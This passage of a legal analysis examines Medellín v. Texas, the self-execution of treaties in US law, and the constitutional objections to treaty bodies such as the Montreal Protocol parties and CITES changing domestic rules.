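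Medellín returned to the Texas courts with the judgment and the memorandum but lost. The Supreme Court agreed with Texas by six votes to three. The opinions, published on FindLaw, show that no justice disputed that *Avena* bound the United States internationally, but the justices disagreed about whether it bound Texas courts.

### Why the majority refused to enforce it

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, looked for domestic effect in the three treaties that Medellín relied on:

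- The Optional Protocol gives the ICJ power to hear disputes about the consular convention. It does not mention the effect of a judgment, and a state can agree to appear before a tribunal without agreeing to obey it.
- Article 94 of the UN Charter contains the duty to obey. Under it, each state in a case "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decision. Roberts accepted the executive's view that this is a promise of future action by a country's political branches, and pointed out that the drafters had not written "shall" or "must".
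- Under the ICJ's own Statute, only states can be parties to a case, and a judgment binds only the parties. Medellín was not one.

Article 94 also lets the other party go to the Security Council if a state ignores a judgment, but the United States has a veto there. Roberts thought the president and the Senate had counted on that veto when they accepted the Charter. He wrote that there would be "nothing to veto" if judgments applied automatically in American courts.

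Chief Justice Roberts was also worried about the consequences of Medellín's argument. Under it, no American court could have questioned whether the ICJ had got the law right, although the Supreme Court had already disagreed with the ICJ about this convention. A later judgment might cancel convictions, and nothing in the argument would stop one from displacing federal statutes as well as state rules. Congress and the president would also have lost their usual choice about whether and how to comply with a judgment.

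Justice John Paul Stevens voted with the majority but thought the case was closer than the other justices in the majority did. He saw no presumption against enforcing treaties, and read "undertakes to comply" as a promise to take further steps. He also urged Texas to hold the hearings anyway, since Texas had caused the original breach and compliance would burden it little. Texas executed Medellín five months later. Sloss (2012) writes in *Executing Foster v. Neilson* that it is unclear whether the state ever gave him the hearing the ICJ required.

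### Justice Breyer's test

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two others, thought it was pointless to search a treaty for words about domestic effect. Countries such as Britain and the Netherlands bring treaties into national law so differently that negotiators have no reason to write a common rule and little chance of agreeing on one. Breyer listed 29 cases in which the Court had held or assumed that treaty provisions were self-executing, and few if any of those provisions clearly addressed domestic effect.

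Breyer proposed more practical questions. Does the provision concern war and peace, or ordinary private rights such as property? Does it set definite standards that judges can apply? Would enforcing it require a new kind of lawsuit, or bring the courts into conflict with Congress or the president? He would have enforced the ICJ judgment because judges review criminal convictions all the time and the president wanted it enforced. He accepted that some other ICJ judgments would fail the test.

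Roberts objected that senators could not be sure what they were voting for if only a judge could say, years later, which parts of a treaty were enforceable. This is a reasonable complaint about a test with so many factors, but relying on the text has a similar weakness. Treaties are usually silent on the question, so the result can depend heavily on one verb. Breyer pointed out that the equally authoritative Spanish version of Article 94 expresses a present obligation, without the tentativeness that the majority found in "undertakes". This did not change the result for Medellín, although the Spanish text of another treaty had changed the result in *Percheman*.

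### The president's memorandum

The Bush administration took the unusual position that the *Avena* judgment had no force of its own in American courts but that the president's memorandum had given it force.

The Court assessed the memorandum under Justice Robert Jackson's framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Under that framework, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, and weakest when the act goes against the will of Congress.

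The government argued that the treaties had implicitly authorised the president to carry them out, which would have put his power at its strongest. Roberts concluded that the president's power was at its weakest, because the Senate had approved these treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic effect until Congress legislated. A president who gave them that effect on his own was therefore contradicting the Senate.

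The government's other main argument relied on the president's established power to settle Americans' claims against foreign governments. Presidents had done this for 200 years with Congress's knowledge, but the Court held that the practice covered civil claims, not criminal judgments. The government could not name an earlier president who had issued such an order to state courts.

A president therefore cannot make an international decision binding on companies just by announcing that the United States will comply. Roberts added that the president may still comply by other lawful means. One is to use a power that Congress has already granted, such as the power to apply Security Council sanctions under the UN Participation Act.

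### What the Court decided and what it left open

The Court held that the *Avena* judgment was not enforceable federal law under the three treaties and that the president could not make it so on his own. It did not rule out a treaty giving direct effect to an international body's decisions. Roberts accepted that a treaty could oblige the United States to apply a tribunal's rulings at home, "so long as the agreement is consistent with the Constitution", but he did not explain what the Constitution would allow.

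Stevens found an example of the necessary wording in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides that decisions of a chamber for deep seabed disputes "shall be enforceable" in each member's territory in the same way as orders of that country's highest court. The United States had not ratified the convention, so the clause had never been tested there. Congress can achieve the same result by statute, as it did when it ordered courts to treat money awards from one international system of investment arbitration like final judgments of a state court.

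The opinion is also unclear about whether a treaty that is not self-executing is law. In an online debate days after the decision, Ted Cruz, who had represented Texas, maintained that all treaties are federal law and that the Court had decided only whether judges could enforce the ones in this case. David Sloss, a law professor, quoted Roberts's statement that the treaty obligations "do not of their own force create domestic law", and objected that the Supremacy Clause covers "all" treaties. Nick Rosenkranz, also a law professor, answered that a treaty is law only to the extent that it purports to be, much like a non-binding resolution of Congress.

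Whether a treaty that courts can't enforce is still domestic law could matter more to agencies than to courts. If it is law, officials may have a duty to follow new decisions made under it when they use their existing powers, a duty they may not have otherwise. Either way, the ruling on the president's memorandum makes it hard for an agency to impose new duties on companies by citing the treaty alone.

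### Earlier rulings in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been refusing to enforce international decisions for decades. Its decision in *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976) concerned Namibia, which South Africa was occupying illegally. In 1971 the Security Council, with American support, called on states to avoid dealings with South Africa that might "entrench its authority" there. Two years later, US Commerce Department officials began visiting South Africa to decide whether an American company could import Namibian seal furs. The State Department warned in writing that approving the imports would break US international obligations. Several people sued to stop the visits and the imports, including Americans whom South Africa had kept out of Namibia.

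In *Diggs v. Richardson*, the court assumed that a Security Council resolution bound the United States and still dismissed the case. The resolution called on governments to act, gave individuals no rights, and dealt with foreign relations. It also contained no "specific standards", since American judges had no experience of deciding what entrenches an occupation. The court expressly left open whether another Security Council resolution could be self-executing. In the much later case of *Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization*, the court cited *Diggs* for the principle that a treaty provision is ordinarily not self-executing if it gives judges no manageable rule to apply.

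The plaintiffs in *Committee of United States Citizens Living in Nicaragua v. Reagan* (1988) were organisations and individuals who opposed American support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and claimed that the war had injured them. The ICJ had ruled in 1986 that this support violated international law, but Congress and President Reagan continued to fund the Contras, as Quimbee's *Committee of U.S. Citizens Living in Nicaragua v. Reagan* recounts. The court held that Article 94 was addressed to governments and gave private people nothing to enforce, a passage Roberts relied on 20 years later. It also held that Congress had overridden any treaty duty by approving the funding.

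The plaintiffs had tried to avoid that second point by arguing that obeying the ICJ is one of the few norms from which no state may depart. The court disagreed, at least where a state disputes the ICJ's jurisdiction, as the United States had.

### A later statute overrides an earlier treaty

The Supremacy Clause lists statutes and treaties together without ranking them. When they conflict, American courts apply whichever came later. The Supreme Court confirmed this in the *Head Money Cases* (1884), in which shipping companies argued that a federal tax of 50 cents on each arriving immigrant conflicted with treaties. The Court held that Congress can change or end a treaty's domestic effect just as it can repeal a statute. In *Cook v. United States* (1933), a newer treaty limiting searches of British ships suspected of smuggling alcohol prevailed over an older statute.

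This rule settles only what American courts will do, and following the statute still puts the United States in breach.

The best-known example involving an international body is *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), an unsuccessful challenge to imports of Rhodesian chrome. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Diggs v. Schultz* explains that the group brought the case for black members of Congress, Zimbabwean exiles and others. The statute at issue, the Byrd Amendment, as reprinted in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1973), barred the president from restricting imports of a strategic material from any non-Communist country as long as imports of the same material from Communist countries were legal. It did not mention Rhodesia by name.

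The UN Participation Act already had a clause overriding other laws, but that clause could not bind a later Congress, so Congress had to legislate again to stop imports from Rhodesia. *An Act To amend the United Nations Participation Act of 1945* (1977) provided that the president's orders against Rhodesia could be enforced despite any other law, and it prevailed because it was the newest statute.

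The last-in-time rule would be awkward to apply if treaty-body decisions had direct effect. Suppose the Senate approves a treaty in 2000, Congress passes a conflicting statute in 2010, and the treaty body tightens a limit in 2020. The statute prevails if the treaty's date counts, but if the decision's date counts, a vote abroad has repealed part of an act of Congress. A court would very probably use the treaty's date, because that is when the president and the Senate consented. The problem does not arise for Montreal adjustments, which have force in US law through the Clean Air Act.

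### Do courts start from a presumption?

Treaties rarely specify their domestic effect, so much depends on what courts assume when they don't. Vázquez (2008), in *Treaties as Law of the Land*, argues that courts should presume a treaty is enforceable in the same circumstances as a statute with the same content, and that only a clear statement that the treaty needs legislation should overcome this presumption. He reads *Medellín* as consistent with this view because he thinks the Court understood Article 94 to give the United States some discretion not to comply, which judges can't exercise for the government.

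Bradley (2009), in *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality*, replies that the "option of noncompliance" in Roberts's opinion was the practical option that comes with holding a veto, not a legal one under the Charter. This is surely right, since the opinion accepts that *Avena* was binding. He thinks courts should ask what the president and the Senate intended, with no general presumption in either direction. At most, in his view, the Court presumed that ICJ judgments lack direct effect, which is reasonable because they are often politically sensitive and the Supremacy Clause does not list them. The Court also noted that nobody in the case had identified a country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding.

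Sloss accepts that the Supremacy Clause doesn't list judgments, but he thinks this proves little because the clause does list treaties, and it is a treaty that requires compliance with the judgment. He argues that if a treaty requiring the United States to do something would bind Texas officials, then a treaty requiring it to obey a tribunal that orders the same thing should bind them too. He limits this argument to duties that leave no discretion and that state officials can help carry out, and he takes no position on whether the Constitution lets the United States give a tribunal such power.

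This is the strongest argument for direct effect, and it would apply to a treaty body's vote as well as to a judgment. But it assumes that agreeing to a known duty is the same as agreeing to whatever duty someone else later chooses. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, argues that the difference between the two explains the case. He writes that Roberts demanded more clarity than the Court had in earlier treaty cases because this treaty would have given a foreign body power over American law. American voters cannot remove the people who run such a body, and Congress cannot change its powers without persuading other countries. A court should therefore insist on a clear statement that the body's decisions will have domestic force. Julian Ku defends the decision on similar grounds.

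McGinnis applies the same reasoning to international agencies as to international courts, so on this reading a treaty body's vote would also need a clear statement. Sloss objects that the words "all Treaties" contain no exception for treaties that delegate power. He also thinks the rule would mislead other countries, because they would get a clear statement when the United States planned to comply at home but no warning when it might not. He would have the Senate attach conditions instead. One would limit the country's international duty to what federal officials already have the power to do, and another would keep a tribunal's judgments from binding state officials until Congress acts.

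Sloss is more persuasive on the text of the Supremacy Clause, but McGinnis better predicts what judges will do. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Medellín* that one "would expect" countries to have "clearly stated" any intention to give ICJ judgments domestic effect. A court that expects a clear statement for the ICJ's judgments is unlikely to expect less for decisions made by a committee of diplomats.

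### The Restatement and the Senate's declarations

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes Restatements, which are summaries of American law that courts often cite. In its 2015 draft of the fourth Restatement on foreign relations law, the Institute adopted no presumption for or against self-execution. It told courts to ask whether the president and the Senate had intended or understood a treaty provision to be directly enforceable, and warned against generalising from *Medellín*'s "unusual circumstances". It kept this basic approach in the final version, published in 2018.

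Vázquez (2016), in *Four Problems with the Draft Restatement's Treatment of Treaty Self-Execution*, objected that courts can't avoid having a default rule when most treaties don't address the question. He also thought the draft failed to distinguish several reasons why a treaty might need a statute. The treaty may call for legislation, be too vague for judges to apply, give nobody a right to sue, or purport to do something that the Constitution reserves for a statute, such as creating a crime. The Senate's intentions make no difference in the case of a crime, because the treaty-makers lack the power to create one.

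The Senate can reduce the uncertainty by attaching a declaration when it approves a treaty. In the early 1990s it began declaring that human rights treaties were not self-executing. According to Bradley, it has made such declarations more often since *Medellín*, and has also started to declare that some treaties are self-executing. Courts have consistently followed declarations that a treaty is not self-executing. Vázquez considers these declarations valid, but Ramsey (2015) argues that the wishes of one country's treaty-makers alone cannot release judges from their constitutional duty to apply treaties.

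A declaration that a whole treaty is not self-executing would almost certainly cover later decisions under it, since a decision could hardly have more domestic force than the treaty that authorizes it. A declaration that the treaty is self-executing is less certain to cover them, because a senator could vote for it with only the existing limits in mind, and a court that wanted a clear statement could require one that mentions future changes.

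### From a judgment to a number in an annex

The reasons that defeated Medellín do not all apply equally to a treaty body that lowers a limit:

| Point | *Avena* judgment | Lower limit in an annex |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the duty | "Undertakes to comply" | Often stronger, such as "shall ensure", but usually still addressed to governments |
| Precision | Hearings, by means the country chooses | A number |
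| Remedy in the treaty | Security Council, with an American veto | Often a procedure among the parties |
| American control | None once the ICJ had jurisdiction | A vote, and under some treaties a right to object |
| Effect | Applies an existing rule to 51 people | Makes a new rule for the future |

Some of these differences favour direct effect. A number is the kind of specific standard that the D.C. Circuit could not find in the Namibia resolution. Unlike a judgment, an annex is part of the treaty, so a court applying the treaty could read the current annex. Where the executive can object to a change, as it can under the shipping convention MARPOL, the political branches keep some of the choice that Roberts wanted to protect.

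The last row of the table is a problem, however. A tribunal at least claims to apply rules that the Senate has approved, but a treaty body that lowers a limit openly makes a new rule, which looks more like legislation. The D.C. Circuit had this concern in *NRDC v. EPA*, and it is more serious when the United States has been outvoted and cannot opt out.

Most treaties would fail to give such decisions direct effect for a simpler reason, before a court reached these questions. Suppose the Senate has approved a treaty under which "each party shall ensure" that its production of a chemical stays below the amount in an annex, and Congress has passed no statute. The parties cut the amount from 100 tonnes to 60, and one American company makes 80. The United States is in breach, but a judge has no rule to apply to the company, because the limit is a national total like those in the Montreal Protocol.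 The government could meet the limit with permits, taxes or a ban, and even under Vázquez's presumption a court would probably leave that choice to Congress or an agency.

A treaty could avoid that difficulty by providing that "no person shall" exceed the limit in the annex, as the parties change it from time to time, and that national courts shall enforce the current limit. That would be at least as clear as the seabed clause that Stevens quoted, and nothing in *Medellín* would prevent a court from applying it. The judge would then have to decide whether the Constitution permits such a provision, which Roberts did not have to do. Even if it does, the new limit could not create a crime without a statute, and unless the treaty or existing law gave somebody the right to sue, the company could probably go on exceeding the limit.

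## Constitutional objections to delegating rule-making abroad

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows an international body to change American law. Lawyers who think this is unconstitutional make five main arguments: the change skipped the procedure for making law, Congress gave away its own power, the decision-makers were not appointed as the Constitution requires, voters cannot remove them, and courts should not read vague statutes as granting hugely important powers.

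These arguments are much stronger against some arrangements than against others. American law can take up a treaty body's vote in three ways:

- Congress can order an American agency to follow the body. Under the ozone statute, Title VI of the Clean Air Act, EPA must tighten its rules when the parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten theirs.
- Congress can pass a statute that applies the body's decisions directly. Under the Endangered Species Act, a new CITES listing makes some imports illegal without any American rule.
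- The president and the Senate can join a self-executing treaty that makes the body's votes binding on people in the United States, with no statute at all. The country does not appear to have such a treaty for votes that change general limits, but *Medellín* does not rule one out.

### The vote skipped the lawmaking procedure

A bill becomes law when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each house override a veto. A treaty needs the approval of the president and two-thirds of the senators present. A treaty body that lowers a limit can change what an American company may do, just as a statute would, without either procedure. The objection is that the new limit is therefore a statute that Congress never passed or a treaty change that the Senate never approved. The D.C. Circuit raised both concerns in *NRDC v. EPA* but avoided ruling on them.

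The main precedent for the objection is *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge acting for the Attorney General let him stay. The immigration statute allowed either house of Congress to cancel such a decision, and in 1975 the House of Representatives did so. The Supreme Court struck down that power by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, which was lawmaking and therefore required passage by the Senate and presentation to the president. If one house of Congress cannot change a person's rights by resolution, a conference of foreign governments arguably cannot do so either.

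The usual reply is that Congress followed the procedure in advance, when it passed Title VI in 1990 and the president signed it with the words "including adjustments" in the text. A footnote in *Chadha*, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh quoted in a 2025 opinion, supports this reply. The Court wrote that the Attorney General's decisions under the immigration statute could look like legislation but did not need a vote in both houses, because the executive was carrying out a statute, judges could check that it stayed within the statute, and Congress could change the statute at any time. The same is true of an EPA rule on ozone-depleting chemicals, so the objection is weak against the ozone statute.

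The footnote offers less support for the wildlife statute, because it concerns American officials and no American official has to act before a CITES vote binds an importer. Defenders must argue instead that Congress may make a law depend on a future event, including one abroad. In *Field v. Clark* (1892) the Supreme Court upheld a tariff statute that told the president to end duty-free entry for sugar, coffee and other goods from countries that taxed American products unfairly, which meant that a foreign parliament could trigger an American tax.

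McGinnis accepts that a president's power can depend on an event, but not on a choice that the statute gives to someone outside the president's control. In his example, Congress could authorise a bailout if interest rates passed a certain level, but not if the heads of certain banks declared a bailout to be in the public interest. A vote by the parties to a treaty falls between the two. It resembles a foreign tariff law in that the parties would vote on the same limits even if no American statute mentioned them, because the limits apply to every party. But Congress reacts to a foreign tariff as an existing fact, whereas it has agreed to adopt the treaty limits, which are written partly for Americans, before seeing them.

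The Senate's role raises a similar problem. In a debate on Curtis Bradley's book, Julian Ku agrees with Bradley that treaty amendments can amount to a delegation of the power to make treaties, and calls the problem understudied. The reply is again that the Senate approved the procedure along with the treaty. This reply is convincing for the Montreal Protocol, which tightly limits what an adjustment can do, but it would be much less convincing for a treaty that let its parties take up any subject.

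The consent argument therefore succeeds only if Congress or the Senate may consent to future decisions. American courts have mostly addressed that question under a different name.

### Nondelegation and the intelligible principle

Article I of the U.S. Constitution gives "all" federal legislative power to Congress. The nondelegation objection holds that Congress cannot transfer this power, and that a statute adopting whatever a treaty body decides does transfer it. American courts agree that Congress cannot transfer its legislative power, but they rarely find that a statute has done so.

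The modern test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the president raise or lower customs duties to offset differences in production costs at home and abroad. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice William Howard Taft, upheld the statute because it gave the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking one, both in 1935. It has upheld instructions as loose as a direction to set "just and reasonable" prices for natural gas.

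Some lawyers hoped that the Supreme Court would tighten the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress did not set the amount but told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect what is "sufficient". For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC set the charge at 25.2% of the relevant revenue. The challengers wanted a fixed cap or rate. The Court rejected the challenge by six votes to three, reasoning that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum because the statute describes who should benefit and which services they should get.

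The challengers also objected that Congress had defined the subsidised services as an "evolving level" of service, which they thought let the FCC redefine the programme as it pleased. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, considered such flexibility almost unavoidable when technology changes, and pointed out that the criteria for choosing services stayed the same. Defenders of a treaty whose limits are updated as the science changes could use this reasoning to argue that even large changes to the limits are acceptable if the standard for making them stays fixed.

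The FCC relies on a private company to forecast the fund's income and costs, so the Supreme Court also had to decide in 2025 how far an agency may depend on outsiders. It relied on two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), it had struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), it had upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal companies proposed prices and an agency approved, rejected or changed them. Under the 2025 opinion, outsiders may make recommendations if the agency keeps the final decision. Near-automatic approval is enough, provided that nothing takes effect without it.

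The ozone statute does not meet that condition, because EPA cannot reject a stricter adjustment. This would be a serious problem if the parties to the Montreal Protocol counted as private, but they probably do not. The Court described the private version of the doctrine as a ban on letting "non-governmental entities" govern, and the worry in *Carter Coal* was that companies would write rules for their competitors. The parties to the Protocol are governments, including the United States. That worry still has some force, since a government may vote with its own manufacturers in mind. But the better view is that delegation to a treaty body raises the ordinary question of whether Congress supplied an intelligible principle.

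A court could find a standard in the Montreal Protocol without much difficulty. The parties may adjust only the limits, dates and damage scores for chemicals already listed, on the basis of scientific and economic assessments, to protect the ozone layer. CITES also has a standard, since its first appendix is for species threatened with extinction that trade affects or may affect. The harder issue is who applies the standard. In every case where the Supreme Court has upheld a broad grant of power, the president or an American agency applied the standard, and an American court could review the result. No American court can set aside a vote of the CITES parties for ignoring the treaty's criteria, although it could perhaps refuse to treat the result as a listing "under" the treaty.

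Kavanaugh's separate opinion in the 2025 case gives some support to both sides. He wrote that the nondelegation doctrine plays an even more limited role in foreign policy, which defenders of international delegations will quote. But his reason was that the president has foreign-affairs powers of his own. That reason supports a statute like the UN Participation Act, which lets the president apply Security Council sanctions, but it gives little support to a power held by a foreign conference. Kavanaugh also argued that grants to independent agencies raise substantial doubts under Article II because the president cannot freely dismiss their heads, and the president has even less control over the CITES parties.

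**The challenge to the HFC statute.** Five weeks later, a refrigerant company trading as Choice tested the doctrine in the D.C. Circuit's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). The AIM Act sets the national limits on HFCs but does not say how EPA should divide them among companies. EPA did so by market share, using each company's three best years between 2011 and 2019. Choice argued that Congress had given EPA no principle for choosing a method.

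The court held that the Act "easily passes muster". It found the principle in the Act's history and structure. Congress had modelled the programme on Title VI, under which EPA had also allocated allowances by market share, so Congress must have expected EPA to do the same again. The court added that dividing a capped number of allowances is a narrow technical job that needs little guidance.

Congress wrote the HFC schedule itself, so the case did not involve a treaty body, but its reasoning still matters for treaties. If judges will take an intelligible principle from an earlier statute that the disputed clause does not mention, they can surely take one from a treaty that a statute adopts by name. Choice Refrigerants (2026) thought that the judges had invented the guidance, and asked the Supreme Court to apply the intelligible principle test strictly or reconsider it. The Climate Litigation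 Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA* records that no judge of the D.C. Circuit had asked for a vote on rehearing the case, and that the Supreme Court refused to hear it on 22 June 2026. The refusal suggests that the justices are in no hurry to return to the subject, though it is not a ruling on the merits.

Delegation raises more concern when breaking the new rule is a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple was convicted of making a designer drug that the DEA had put in Schedule I by temporary order. They objected that the Attorney General, not Congress, had made the drug illegal, and argued that Congress must give more than an "intelligible principle" when it lets someone else define a crime.

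The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions. It did not decide whether Congress must give stricter guidance when it delegates the power to define crimes, because the statute was specific enough either way. Before issuing an order, the Attorney General had to find an "imminent hazard to the public safety", consider the drug's history of abuse and the risk to public health, and give 30 days' notice. The order lapsed after a year unless the Attorney General extended it by up to six months.

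Few of those safeguards apply when an international vote widens an American criminal law. A CITES listing does not expire, and no American official has to make a finding first. An American official does issue DEA's orders under the 1961 drug convention, but need not find that the drug is dangerous. A person facing prison for breaking a rule that foreign delegates wrote would therefore be the best plaintiff to raise the nondelegation objection. The objection is weak against EPA's rules on chemicals, and will stay weak unless at least two more justices join the three who dissented in 2025.

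### Nobody appointed the decision-makers

Article II requires the president to appoint the principal officers of the United States with the Senate's consent. Under *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), anyone who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer. Other countries' delegates to a treaty body are not appointed this way. The objection is that if their votes change American law, they are exercising an officer's authority without the required appointment.

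Law professor John Yoo made this argument in 1998 against the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose international inspectors can enter American facilities. McGinnis had made a similar one ten years earlier as a Justice Department official, when he told a Senate committee that Congress could not give direct effect to the decisions of trade panels set up with Canada. The later North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had similar panels, which decided whether American companies were entitled to extra duties on Canadian and Mexican goods sold below cost.

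Defenders reply that only people who hold office under American law need an appointment, and that an international official holds office under a treaty. McGinnis finds this reply inadequate and asks how the decision of an official who acts only under international law can change an American's rights at home. One possible answer is that courts routinely enforce private arbitration awards and foreign judgments, and nobody objects to how the arbitrators were chosen. But American courts can refuse to enforce an award that violates public policy, and they could not do the same if a treaty made an international body's votes automatically binding.

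The early history gives more support to defenders of delegation. The Jay Treaty of 1794 between the United States and Britain set up mixed commissions to make "conclusive" decisions on several subjects, including debts that Americans owed to loyalists. The Senate approved the American commissioners, but they were a minority. In January 1796 Alexander Hamilton defended the commissions, arguing that the treaty power was broad enough to allow them. When the House later debated paying for the treaty, Congressman John Page complained that it had created "a kind of supreme court of appeals" unknown to American law, but the treaty went ahead. In the nineteenth century, however, the American government raised constitutional objections to international courts for slave traders, a precedent that Ku takes seriously.

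The appointments objection has very little force against the ozone statute, because the head of EPA, whom the Senate confirms, signs the rule. Congress has used a similar method for chemical weapons. According to Daugirdas, it required international inspectors to have a warrant from an American judicial official before searching private premises without consent, and she thinks this solves the problem. The warrant requirement clearly solves the search problem, and it solves most of the appointments problem because the inspectors cannot force their way in on their own authority.

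The Endangered Species Act has no such official. Even there, the objector has to explain what office a foreign environment minister holds by voting at a conference every three years. The minister's right to vote comes from CITES and would be the same without the Act. This objection is therefore weaker than a nondelegation challenge to a direct statutory grant of power. It fits a standing tribunal or a permanent inspectorate much better than a meeting of states.

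### Voters cannot remove them

Americans can vote against a president whose EPA appointee issues a rule they dislike, but they have no vote against most of the governments that adopt a treaty limit, and some of those governments do not answer to voters. Yoo complained in 2000 that international organisations "lack American openness and accountability" (quoted in Hathaway 2008, *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*). McGinnis adds that officials abroad work under less public scrutiny, which makes it easier for interest groups to get what they want from them.

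He also worries that a president could enforce an international decision and blame the foreigners who made it. The Supreme Court had a similar concern in *New York v. United States* (1992), where it stopped Congress from ordering states to pass laws, partly because voters would not know which government to hold responsible.

No clause of the Constitution makes this objection a separate ground for striking down a statute, so its legal effect is indirect. It gives judges a reason to demand clear language, as the *Medellín* majority did, and it explains why the other objections appeal to people who would readily let an American agency hold the same power.

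Replies to these objections vary in quality. The best is that Congress can take back the authority it delegated, as it did for methyl bromide in 1998. Galbraith points to other checks that the framers did not foresee, including administrative agencies, the structure of international law and occasionally the states. In her view, a president who avoids Congress is only choosing a different kind of constraint. An EPA rule, for example, goes through public comment and can be challenged in court.

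Repealing a treaty limit is harder than refusing to adopt it. If the limit needs a new statute before it applies domestically, either house of Congress can block it by doing nothing. If it applies automatically, opponents must pass a repeal through both houses and either get the president's approval or override a veto. Advance consent is meant to shift the advantage from people who oppose a change to people who support it, and one can reasonably object to that.

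Other scholars think the worry is exaggerated. Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, argue that the fear of lost sovereignty is misinformed. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* quotes their conclusion that non-trivial delegations are "quite rare". McGinnis objects that they overlooked the NAFTA panels but concedes that delegations with domestic force are not yet a large part of American law. Such delegations do seem to be few, although CITES listings and ship-pollution amendments are not trivial, since both carry criminal penalties. Their rarity answers only the claim that the country has already lost control, and does not help a court decide the next case.

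McGinnis limits his concern about delegation to international decisions that have force in American law, because other decisions change that law only if Congress or the president acts. He reports that Edward Swaine, another law professor, has questioned this limit because an international obligation can affect what the United States does even if no court will enforce it. McGinnis replies that many foreign actions affect the United States without being law there.

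His own account of the World Trade Organization rather supports Swaine. The organisation's rulings have no direct force in American courts, but if the United States ignores one, the organisation can authorise other countries to raise tariffs on American goods. Those countries choose goods whose producers will lobby Washington. An American exporter can therefore lose business because of a decision that never became American law. Keeping treaty bodies' decisions from having direct force in court protects the lawmaking procedure, but it does not give voters control over what those bodies decide.

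### Major questions

The newest objection relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts presume that Congress does not use vague words to hand over decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to stop a $430 billion cancellation of student debt and a vaccine requirement for 84 million people. In a dispute about a new limit set by a treaty body, a company would argue that an agency lacks the power to impose the limit because it is very costly and the statute does not clearly authorise it.

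The government's obvious answer is that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it there, because Congress normally means to give the president wide latitude abroad. The question came up in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026. President Donald Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under a 1977 emergency statute that lets the president "regulate" imports. The Court held, six to three, that the power to regulate imports under the statute does not include the power to impose tariffs.

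The six justices disagreed on the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts, with Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied partly on the major questions doctrine and rejected an exception for foreign affairs. Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have recognised the exception. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the Court as split into three camps. So no majority supported either applying the doctrine to foreign affairs or exempting them. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

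Roberts also did not state a general rule. He stressed that the Constitution gives the power over peacetime tariffs to Congress alone, and left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". A limit on what American factories may produce looks more like a tariff than a military decision, since the president has no independent power to regulate domestic industry. By that reasoning, which only three justices have endorsed, an agency could not escape the doctrine just by pointing out that a rule began as a vote abroad.

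The doctrine is a rule for reading statutes, so Congress can satisfy it by writing clearly. It did so in Title VI, which names adjustments and orders EPA to act on them. The objection is therefore weak against the ozone statute even if an adjustment costs a great deal.

The ship-pollution statute is more open to challenge because its wording on accepting annex amendments is vague. Opponents of an IMO charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions could combine Murray's argument about that wording with *Learning Resources*, in which all six justices in the majority treated taxing as different in kind from regulating. The government could answer that an IMO charge, unlike a tariff, would not raise money for the US Treasury. It is uncertain which side would win.

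According to a post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, the Supreme Court could leave the intelligible-principle test alone in 2025 because it had already addressed much of the nondelegation concern by ending *Chevron* deference and developing the major questions doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh made the same point. A future court that disliked an international delegation would probably read the statute narrowly before it considered striking it down.

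### Where each objection has force

| Objection | EPA must follow the vote | A statute applies the vote directly | A treaty applies the vote, with no statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmaking procedure | Weak: EPA acts under a statute | Serious, unless advance consent is enough | Serious, and the House has never voted |
| Nondelegation | Weak if the treaty confines the vote | Unsettled, and strongest for crimes | Unsettled: the test grew up around statutes |
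| Appointments | Very weak | Moderate, less for a meeting of states | Moderate, with the Jay Treaty against it |
| Accountability | Political: Congress can repeal | Political, with no agency to hear complaints | Political, and strongest here |
| Major questions | Weak where the duty is clear | Depends on the wording | Overlaps with the demand for a clear statement |

A company challenging a delegation also has to consider what it would gain by winning. In *IGas*, NRDC argued that Choice would gain nothing, because if the court struck down EPA's power to hand out allowances, the separate ban on importing HFCs without an allowance would remain and nobody could import any. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that Congress would not have wanted the ban without allowances, so striking down EPA's power would also strike down the ban.

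Title VI would be easier to preserve in part. If a court removed only the words that bring in adjustments, the timetable Congress enacted in 1990 would still work, and companies would return to its slower dates, at least in theory. EPA could then reissue the same strict schedule under its separate powers to act on new science or better substitutes, which it also relied on for HCFCs in 2009. A successful challenge might therefore have effect only until EPA wrote a new rule, which may help explain why nobody has brought one.

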